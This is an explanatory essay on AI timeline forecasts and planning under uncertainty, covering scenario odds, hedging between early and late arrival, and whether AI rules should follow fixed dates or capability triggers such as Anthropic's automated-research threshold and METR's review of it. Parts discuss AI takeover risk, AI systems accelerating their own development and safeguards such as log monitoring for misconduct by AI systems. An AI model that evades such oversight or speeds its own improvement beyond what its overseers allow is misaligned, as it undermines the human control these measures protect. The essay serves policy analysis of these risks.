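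AI forecasters can also separate governments' decisions about whether to slow AI down from the difficulty of automating research, which governments can't choose. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts did this, but the OECD's scenarios mix the two. In one OECD scenario, progress could stall either because current methods reach their limits or because governments stop it, so forecasters would have to split the scenario in two before putting odds on it.

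### How a high case became "business as usual"

The IPCC's next major report, in 2013, used four new pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it implies for 2100. Its developers designed it as a high-emissions case, near the top of the range researchers had published for a world without climate policy.

It was also the only one of the four pathways that assumed no effort to limit emissions, so many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and presented its effects as what would happen if the world carried on as it was.

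Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, which looked less plausible every year. It led to almost 5°C of warming, compared with about 3°C under the policies of the time. Hausfather and Peters worried that exaggerating the likely damage would make the problem seem hopeless, and asked researchers to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case.

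Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still useful for studying the decades to 2050. Both sides had a point, because a pathway can fit the first fifteen years and still be a poor guide to coal use in 2090.

Readers can make the same mistake about the default path in a scenario like *AI 2040*. "Default" describes an assumption, but in ordinary English it also suggests what will probably happen. The scenario's authors think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course, but even they put its probability at no more than 50%.

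The 2030 date is easier to defend than RCP8.5, though. That pathway was near the top of the published range, whereas 2030 was about the middle of Larsen's own estimate when the project began. Since then, cheaper solar power and new policies have pulled emissions away from RCP8.5, while METR's November report has persuaded several forecasters that AI research could be automated before 2030.

The two scenarios also give governments different amounts of time to change course. RCP8.5 runs to 2100, so governments had decades and could check their progress against each year's emissions. A default path that ends in 2030 gives them a few years at most. If that path had come with odds of 5%, a government might still want to know why, since a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of AI by 2030 would be alarming.

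### Putting odds back in

Some authors keep the scenarios and add odds. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes three speeds of progress over 36 months and gives a 5% chance to a plateau, 50% to the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. European companies and officials can see from these odds that the institute considers a plateau much less likely than the other two. They can also dispute the 5% more easily than the word "plausible".

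But the odds are only as clear as the categories. The institute's plateau means marginal improvement, and its middle speed means roughly the pace of recent years, so progress at half that pace doesn't fit anywhere. Some of the OECD's experts expected a slowdown close to this. The accelerated category is too broad, ranging from AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research to AI that might match people at most mental work. A reader who took the 45% as the chance of full automation within three years would be badly misled.

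Authors who distrust a single number can give a range, as *AI 2040* does with 25% to 50% for a race. The range shows how much its authors disagree and still rules out both "almost certain" and "negligible", but readers can't tell from it which author to believe.

Odds can also correct a bias in scenario writing. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts imagined several detailed futures for a country. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes often added up to well over 100%, because imagining each future had made it more believable without making the others less so. Several vivid AI scenarios could have the same effect on their writers and readers, unless someone makes sure the probabilities total no more than 100%.

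Tetlock later proposed a different hybrid with Peter Scoblic, in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Forecasters are much better at questions about the next year than about the next decade. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggested using scenarios to identify early events that would show where the world was heading, then asking forecasters for the odds on those events.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives each of the OECD's four futures a 25% chance. They then estimate the chance that, within a year, independent evaluators will find that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company: 1% if progress is stalling, 5% if it is slowing, 20% if it is continuing and 60% if it is accelerating. The overall chance of that finding is about 22%. If the evaluators do find it, the probability of the accelerating future rises from 25% to 70%.

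The forecasts are informative before the question is resolved. If a group with a good record puts the chance at 40%, it must be giving acceleration about a 60% chance, assuming it splits the rest evenly among the other three. Officials would learn this a year early without asking anyone to predict 2030.

It is hard to find questions whose answers differ between the scenarios soon enough. Task length, the measure the OECD used, is poor at distinguishing "continues" from "accelerates". If the first doubling takes seven months in both, task length after a year is only about 6% greater in the accelerating scenario, a difference far too small to detect in METR's data. After 56 months, it is more than 100 times as great.

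Asking what is causing acceleration could distinguish the scenarios earlier. In the OECD's accelerating future, AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, and evaluators can look for that inside a company before it has much effect on test scores. When METR looked for it at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project had odds to compare with the result. The same result could not count against any of the OECD's four futures because they had no odds attached.

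## How should one plan when the year is this uncertain?

Someone with well-judged odds for every year still has to decide how to act on them. In Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, TED-AI was most likely to arrive during the next US presidential term, but the chance of that was only 35%. A government that prepared only for that term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong time.

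Toby Ord used this example in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. He thinks most people should stop trying to settle whether AI will come soon or late and choose plans that allow for both.

### Uncertainty is not permission

The experts who disagree about the date come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Ord thinks everyone should therefore spread their probability widely. He suggests that blending the forecasts of three experts with very different medians would be a reasonable approach. Blending means averaging the probabilities. If three forecasters put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 60%, 20% and 5% (invented figures), a person who trusted them equally would put it at about 28%.

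A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible may feel free to assume 2045, since nobody can prove it wrong. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He extended the example in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026). The town needs an evacuation plan because the eruption might come within a year, too soon to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, because the eruption might be ten years away.

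The minister might instead decide to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be possible. There was a partial counterexample in November 2026, when METR's report on Anthropic moved several forecasts while people still ran the research. But if the new forecasts are right, that warning came about a year ahead at most. That may be enough time to carry out an existing plan, but a government that only starts planning then will probably be too late.

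### A worked choice

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of three projects. An emergency plan for a sudden jump in AI's abilities takes months to write and soon goes out of date. A program to train officials takes about three years to produce results, and a new research institute takes most of a decade. The foundation thinks AI research has a 30% chance of becoming fully automated early, a 40% chance in the middle period and a 30% chance late. The table shows invented scores for how much good each project would do.

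| Project | Early (30%) | Middle (40%) | Late (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Training scheme | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Research institute | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

The expected value is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. For the emergency plan, that is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.1.

If the foundation planned for the most likely period, it would choose the training scheme, which is the worst of the three projects. The middle period is only slightly more likely than the other two, and its best project does less good than theirs. With early and late arrival equally likely, the training scheme would be the best choice only if the middle period had more than a 60% chance.

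The other two projects are closer than they look. If the chance of early arrival fell from 30% to 24% and the chance of late arrival rose by the same amount, the institute would outscore the emergency plan. On Kokotajlo's January odds (28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 37% for later), the emergency plan scores 3.9 and the institute 3.7. Forecasters disagree by far more than six points, so the foundation shouldn't expect a better forecast to settle the choice. It would learn more by checking the scores, for example by asking whether anyone would use the emergency plan.

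Early arrival may also deserve extra weight because the world would be least prepared for it. If that lack of preparation doubles the good an emergency plan would do, the plan's score for early arrival rises to 20 and its expected value to 7.1, more than twice the institute's. Ord recommends this kind of hedging to governments, academics and civil society, which he thinks neglect the early dates. He worries that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

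If the foundation can divide its money instead of choosing one project, it should usually fund a mixture, because the first part of a project's budget tends to do more good than the last. Suppose a quarter of the money buys half of a project's benefit (so that benefit grows with the square root of spending), and the benefits of different projects add up. The best division is then about 50% for the emergency plan, 30% for the institute and 20% for the training scheme. This mixture scores 5.8, compared with 4.1 for spending everything on the emergency plan. With the doubled early score, the emergency plan's share rises to 75%, leaving 25% for the other two.

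One person can't easily divide a career between early and late timelines, but Ord argues that individuals don't need to hedge as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. In his view, someone already in a position to influence an AI company next year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focus on very early arrival while high-school students focus on later dates, even if they all agree about the odds.

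### How much does a slow project lose?

Ord used to think it was too late for him to write another book about AI. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting planning, writing, the publisher's schedule, and a year or more for people to read it and act on it. He then noticed that he gave transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Even if the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrived, its expected value was still 80% of what it would have been if he had ignored that possibility.

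One can judge any slow project by multiplying what it would achieve by the chance that there is time for it, then comparing the result with the best quick alternative. If that chance is 50%, the slow project has to do more than twice as much good as the quick one to be the better choice. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because time could run out, which hardly matters if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative.

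Ord gives examples of such projects. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Around 2016 Allan Dafoe told Ord about AI governance, a field Dafoe was trying to start, which now employs hundreds of people. But both projects succeeded, and anyone deciding whether to found an organisation should consider the average new organisation, including those that closed after two years. Ord's overall guess is more modest than 10 or 100 times. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he thinks it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

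Another difficulty with slow work is that the world will have changed by the time it is finished. By 2035 the US will have had at least one new president, and different companies may be leading in AI. Export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. AI may have put many people out of work, which could make slowing it down popular. Ord concludes that people planning for late arrival should take more seriously ideas that no government would accept today, and avoid work that depends on who is in charge now. For example, he sees no point in Europe starting to build its own alternative to American systems if AI is two years away, but thinks this could be the most important thing Europe does if AI is ten years away.

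### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay, but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because of his own forecast. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years (by about September 2028) and 50% within five (by about March 2031). Other experts' opinions made his forecast slightly wider and later, but not enough to change his conclusion.

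His other reasons were about leverage, meaning how much difference the same work makes depending on when AI arrives. Few people are working on the problem now. It is easier to aim at a situation that resembles today's, and people tend to think more practically about next year than about 2040. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. Finally, he expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes later, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

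That last claim could matter as much as the leverage. In the worked example, the emergency plan does little good unless AI arrives early. If the people who wrote it had learned things that stayed useful, and it therefore scored 5 in the middle period and 4 in the late one, its expected value would rise from 4.1 to 6.2 with the same odds and early score.

A post on Multiplier shows how leverage can reverse a real decision. Someone is considering spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40% more effective in each year afterwards until 2036. If they treat the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equals the seven years they would have without the degree.

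Important decisions about AI will come both before and after any milestone. The post therefore divides their total importance among four periods, using figures that Greenblatt endorsed: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. By taking the degree, the student would lose the 15 points before 2029 but have 40% more effect on the 45 points from 2029 to 2036. That is a gain of 18 points, so the degree is the better choice.

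The post then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these weights, the student gives up 44 points for a gain of about 17, so the student should start work at once.

The threefold multiplier is crude, according to the post, because it comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the student doesn't need an accurate figure, because the decision changes once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as later work (18 divided by 15). Anyone who finds Greenblatt's reasons moderately convincing will probably put the multiplier above 1.2. A degree that made the student twice as effective would be much harder to turn down, since the multiplier would have to exceed 3.

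MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that leverage can also favour later dates. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if people would then use their freedom well. MacAskill and Taylor think this is more likely if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, chiefly because there is more time to stop a small group from seizing power. They estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. They expect 2045 to be worse than either earlier date, mostly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

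MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass that test. They doubt that funders would, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. They favour dates more than ten years away for people working on how well the future goes if there is no takeover. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his own view. He doubts that so much of the work should have that aim, and he doubts that such work has more leverage if automation comes later, but he is very unsure.

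MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, and nobody can measure the value of a future. But their estimate is small enough that Greenblatt's advice still holds for many people. Dividing Multiplier's threefold advantage by 1.5 leaves a twofold advantage, well above what the student needs. Their note is more persuasive about money, because a funder can save it for later, while a student can't do the same with their time in 2027.

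Delaney points out that the right emphasis also depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may expect it mainly if AI arrives unusually early, so preparing for an early arrival would prevent the most harm. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AI comes soon might do more good by preparing for a late arrival, when success is at least possible. Two people with the same forecast could therefore reasonably choose opposite careers. Delaney thinks the case for preparing for an early arrival is slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for a date around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, while admitting that this is very simplistic.

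Early-focused work may do more than a little harm if AI comes late. A commenter on Greenblatt's reply thinks Anthropic has used the possibility of early arrival to justify building more advanced AI so that it can work on safety at the frontier. If AI would otherwise have been decades away, that may have wasted valuable time. Greenblatt's advice is easier to defend for writing emergency procedures or testing models than for anything that speeds AI up.

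### Doing acceptably in every future

Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi in November, suggested a way to judge plans without exact odds. A plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

This test is sensible for a government but seems too strict for an individual, because it would rule out the research institute even if plenty of other people were working on emergency plans. It makes more sense to apply the test to everyone's combined work, as Ord does with his portfolio. That combined work doesn't pass at the moment, since Mowshowitz has not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027.

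Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a more systematic approach called robust decision making. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan, instead of agreeing on a forecast and finding the best plan for it, and use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. When a water agency in southern California tried this, the analysts found that its plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imported supplies. The agency could then consider how to protect itself against that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

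One common measure in this method is regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. Suppose the foundation adds a fourth option, a small permanent office that does some emergency planning, training and research. It scores 4 if AI arrives early and 3 if AI arrives in the middle period or late. The table gives the regret for each option.

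| Project | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Training scheme | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Research institute | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Permanent office | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The permanent office has the least bad worst case. It is also the only option that scores at least 3 in every period, so it is the only acceptable one if the foundation sets 3 as its minimum. But its expected value is 3.3, compared with 4.1 for the emergency plan. If the foundation trusts its probability estimates, choosing the office means giving up about a fifth of the good it could expect to do.

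The office makes more sense when people have to decide together and can't agree on the odds. Suppose two officials both give the middle period 40%, but one gives early arrival 10% and the other 50%. The first scores the institute at 4.8, the office at 3.1 and the emergency plan at 2.3. The second scores the emergency plan at 5.9, the office at 3.5 and the institute at 1.6. Because the office is second on both lists, each official can accept it without conceding anything about the forecast. If they were willing to average their odds, they would return to 30%, 40% and 30%, and the emergency plan would again score highest.

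Robust plans are also attractive when a bad enough outcome would be permanent. The scores in the example count a one-point loss as equally bad wherever it occurs, but falling from 1 to 0 might mean losing control of AI for good. Someone who maximises expected value can handle this by giving that outcome a very low score, and the two methods will then often lead to the same plan. Greenblatt prefers this approach and includes such risks, along with the chance that his model is wrong, in his estimates. In a separate discussion he objected to a stricter rule, under which people act only if an action looks good for every probability they find plausible. He argued that on most hard questions the plausible probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so people who followed that rule would do nothing.

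Robust decision making mostly avoids that problem because analysts judge inaction like any other plan. In the worked example, doing nothing would have regrets of 10, 5 and 8. But the answer still depends on which futures the analysts include, so even those who say they aren't using odds have decided which possibilities are worth testing. If they add a future in which AI takes over next month, every plan fails there, so it doesn't help them choose between plans. If they leave out early arrival, the institute has the smallest worst regret.

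Ord also warned about regret, telling Wiblin that people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work useless. That feeling is a poor guide, because a good decision can still turn out badly. Someone could just as easily feel foolish after working on emergency plans for ten years if nothing happened.

### What the November forecasts change

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Suppose the foundation responds by raising its estimate for early arrival (now meaning before 2029) to 60%, with 25% for the middle period and 15% for later. The emergency plan would then score about 6.7, the permanent office 3.6 and the institute 1.7. With Kokotajlo's January odds, the emergency plan and the institute had almost the same score.

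The case for Ord's book also weakens. Someone who started one in November 2026 would expect it to have an effect around the end of 2031. The chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 and makes the book useless removes 35% to 65% of its expected value, and AI could still arrive first in the four years after that. If 20% of the value is left, the book would have to do more than five times as much good as the best quick project to be the better choice. Some books might, but far fewer than when the loss was 20%. The loss would be somewhat smaller if the book could still help after TED-AI arrived, which is plausible because Ord's estimate was for a more demanding milestone.

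The November forecasts also change what counts as a quick project, since an emergency plan that takes eighteen months to write is no use if AI automates its own research next summer. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He and his colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warned that if an American company trained a SAR soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself, so the companies urgently need better security.

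Unlike the foundation's projects, a pause changes the odds. If it moved 20 percentage points of probability from early arrival to late, the institute's score would nearly double, from 1.7 to 3.3. People who want to write books and found research fields therefore have a strong interest in others winning more time. One commenter on Ord's essay thought that researchers overlook this, studying the problems powerful AI would create without asking how anyone would solve them if it came soon. The commenter's best answer was to pause AI, though they were still looking for others.

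The SAR forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner who thinks a pause is fairly likely should therefore assign a lower probability to early arrival than the forecasters did, but only if enough people keep working to bring the pause about.

Much of the advice is the same as before November. A register of AI chips was worth starting when Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, and it is worth starting now. The same is true of an evacuation plan in Ord's sense, which means deciding in advance who would do what if a company announced that AI had taken over its research. A school student who couldn't contribute much before 2029 should still prepare for the 2030s, because those are the only years their work can affect. A person with a slow project that would do ten times as much good as anything else should continue with it even if the chance of finishing in time is only 15%.

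It would also be unwise to reorganise one's life around each new forecast. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Someone who followed them by dropping a slow project in January 2025, starting another a year later and dropping that one in November 2026 would have finished neither. A team that can choose new work every few months loses little by following the latest evidence. But a doctorate or an institute is much harder to restart if the date moves later again, so before leaving or closing one, people should want better evidence than a forecast that moved by years within a single year.

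## Should rules be tied to a year or to a measured capability?

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether full automation of AI research is months or decades away. Illinois will require audits of AI companies from 2028. The European Union's duties for "high-risk" AI start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year.

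Lawmakers could instead use a *trigger*, a measured capability or event that sets off an action agreed in advance. A law might require much stronger security at any company where AI has doubled the pace of research. It would apply whenever that happened, whether in 2027 or 2047, so forecasting the year might seem unnecessary.

### Will automation arrive before the rules?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland each forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The chances below come from drawing straight lines between each forecaster's published 10%, 50% and 90% dates, so they could easily be off by five percentage points.

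| Rule | Start | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10% | 10% | Under 10% |
| EU high-risk uses, Illinois audits | December 2027 to January 2028 | Just over 50% | 30% | 20% |
| EU high-risk products | August 2028 | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The chances were higher by November, when Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. An AC is less capable than a TED-AI, so to be consistent, each of them had to give an AC at least a 35% chance of arriving before the Illinois audits begin.

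Auditors can still find problems at a company whose AI writes all the code, and may find more of them, so those audits don't have a 35% chance of being useless. The EU's rules on hiring protect job applicants, who need the protection whether or not AI companies still employ programmers. The table's figures are also for automated coding, and full automation of research would come later. A legislator who thinks companies or governments might slow AI down should lower all the figures.

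The question matters most for a rule that has to be working before the milestone arrives. Suppose that in August 2026 a legislator was choosing whether to start audits in January 2027 or January 2028. The earlier start would mean paying for an extra year of audits, but it would reduce the risk of an AC arriving with no auditors in place. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it cuts that risk by a little over 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if being unprepared would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as a year of audits costs. On Lifland's forecast (taking his chance for January 2027 as 5%), the risk falls by 15 points, and the harm would have to be about seven times the cost. Anyone who thinks the harm could be a hundred times the cost would choose the earlier start on either forecast.

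The great advantage of a fixed date is that no company can dispute whether it has arrived. Companies know when to hire compliance staff, and regulators know when to start checking. But legislators can still move the date. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. On these three forecasts, the delay raised the chance of an AC arriving before those duties apply from almost zero to between 20% and 50%.

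### Anthropic's line and OpenAI's

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which would be close to full automation. It will also treat the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

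Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, its gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic measures against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.

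At the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically, find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish the results for outside review.

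None of these plans is a pause. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do much more. For example, it says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive couldn't use its systems to cause a catastrophe. But it wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

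Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. The officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded publicly to METR's report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rival companies' AI already poses. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it put five versions into effect between February and July 2026.

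OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar category, called AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise that either from an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from models improving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. High calls for stronger security, and Critical for a halt in development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

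Anthropic's threshold is twice the old pace, while OpenAI's speed test for Critical is five times the pace of 2024. The same acceleration could therefore cross one company's threshold and fall far short of the other's. OpenAI's test also takes time to confirm. If research ran at five times its old pace for three months before anyone was satisfied that the speedup would last, AI would advance in that time by as much as it used to in fifteen months. OpenAI had warned in its 2023 framework that a burst of progress "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

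Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as another measure of the pace of AI. Perplexity is roughly how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It is easy to calculate and leaves little to argue about, but it misses whatever a model gains in later training and doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement.

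### Had Anthropic crossed its line?

In August, Anthropic publicly answered no. METR, which also read the private version of the company's risk report, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have been past the threshold in July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it was not, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In November, after reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi). Her view is compatible with the July one, since Anthropic had almost four more months to speed up.

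On 10 November, Anthropic changed its answer and told prospective investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count what it expects as well as what it observes.

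A forecast had set off a trigger that was supposed to replace forecasts. There is a good reason to allow this, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can inspect a forecast only if the company publishes it. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study, and Zinner notes that it hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

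Even the observed part is hard to settle. In METR's central measurement, the pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is around a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. At those odds, a company would act at once if its rule applied whenever it couldn't rule out having crossed the line, but not if the rule required that it probably had. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company must be that progress has doubled. If "plausible" had been enough, METR's judgement would have put Anthropic over the line by 15 July, almost four months before the company said so itself.

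Toby Ord has a different objection. As Rodriguez explains it, Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. By Ord's reasoning, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump, which would be well below the threshold. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

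Anthropic was also judging itself on a question that could affect its share price. The filing in which it announced its determination was for a share sale that could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It isn't obvious which answer would have helped the share price. Crossing the line might worry regulators, but some investors would be glad to hear that the company's research was speeding up.

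Outside review is a limited check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could publish that finding but had no power to stop anything. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when its models cross the automated-research threshold and its risk report is heavily redacted, but Anthropic's own officials decide whether both conditions apply. Anthropic did invite METR in before declaring the threshold met. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least let someone with legal authority read the evidence.

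### A safeguard that takes eighteen months

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and a capability trigger goes off six months before AI research is fully automated. If work starts when the trigger goes off, the safeguard will be ready a year late. To finish in time, whoever builds it has to start a year before the trigger goes off, and so has to rely on a forecast.

The time measurement takes makes the problem worse. METR's study took eleven weeks and was published a week later. If a six-month warning begins when a study like that starts, only about three months remain once it is published, and the safeguard is 15 months late. Faster progress also shortens the warning. If the pace doubles, a capability that used to appear a year before full automation will appear six months before it.

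AI could speed up work on the safeguard too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with more secure versions of its own. But even if AI cut the work from 18 months to nine, the safeguard in the original example would still be three months late. Some of the slowest steps, such as passing a law or negotiating with another country, may not get any faster.

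The August forecasts show when work on an 18-month safeguard would have to start if it had to be ready before an AC.

| Forecast | Start for a 90% chance of being ready | Start for a 50% chance | Chance of being ready if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July 2025 | May 2026 | 40% |
| Halstead | July 2025 | July 2027 | 60% |
| Lifland | December 2025 | July 2028 | 75% |

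When they published these forecasts, it was already too late under all three to have a 90% chance of getting the safeguard ready in time. Starting in December 2026 still gives a fair chance, while waiting for a trigger with six months' warning gives none. The drawback of starting now is that the safeguard might go unused for a long time, since Lifland thought an AC had an even chance of arriving after January 2030.

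Planners can reduce that cost by splitting the work. If 13 of the 18 months go on design, hiring and testing, which are fairly cheap, planners can do those now and leave the five months of expensive construction until the trigger is met. Chip registers and monitoring equipment for data centres, which Plan A relies on, could both begin this way.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of beating its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months after setting the goal. Five weeks later, it announced that it had met its research threshold, for which this work is one of the planned safeguards. If it had waited for the threshold before starting and the work had taken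 as long, it would have finished in late June 2027. On the earliest of the November estimates, a SAR would have existed for four months by then.

### Whichever comes first

A law can use both methods. Illinois could keep its 2028 date but require audits sooner if an independent evaluator finds that AI has, say, doubled the pace of research at a leading company. Companies would still have a date to plan for, and if the evaluator missed the speedup, audits would still start in 2028.

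Suppose the trigger catches 70% of early arrivals in time, which is a guess. The chance of an AC arriving before the audits then falls from 20% to 6% on Lifland's August forecast, and from just over 50% to about 16% on Kokotajlo's. Even an unreliable trigger is useful with a fixed date as a backstop, as long as the auditors are ready. If they need a year to recruit staff, the state has to pay for that before the date arrives or the trigger is met.

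Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law to address the problem of companies judging themselves. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could block its training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, so they might notice an acceleration sooner than METR could in a single study. The proposal also includes limits on AI self-improvement and measures to control the pace of development.

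The power to block training can make up for some of the missing warning. In the example, the safeguard is a year late. If regulators can stop development for a year when the trigger is met, the safeguard will be ready in time even if no one forecast the date. But that power also takes time to create, especially if it has to cover companies in more than one country.

### Asking for more time

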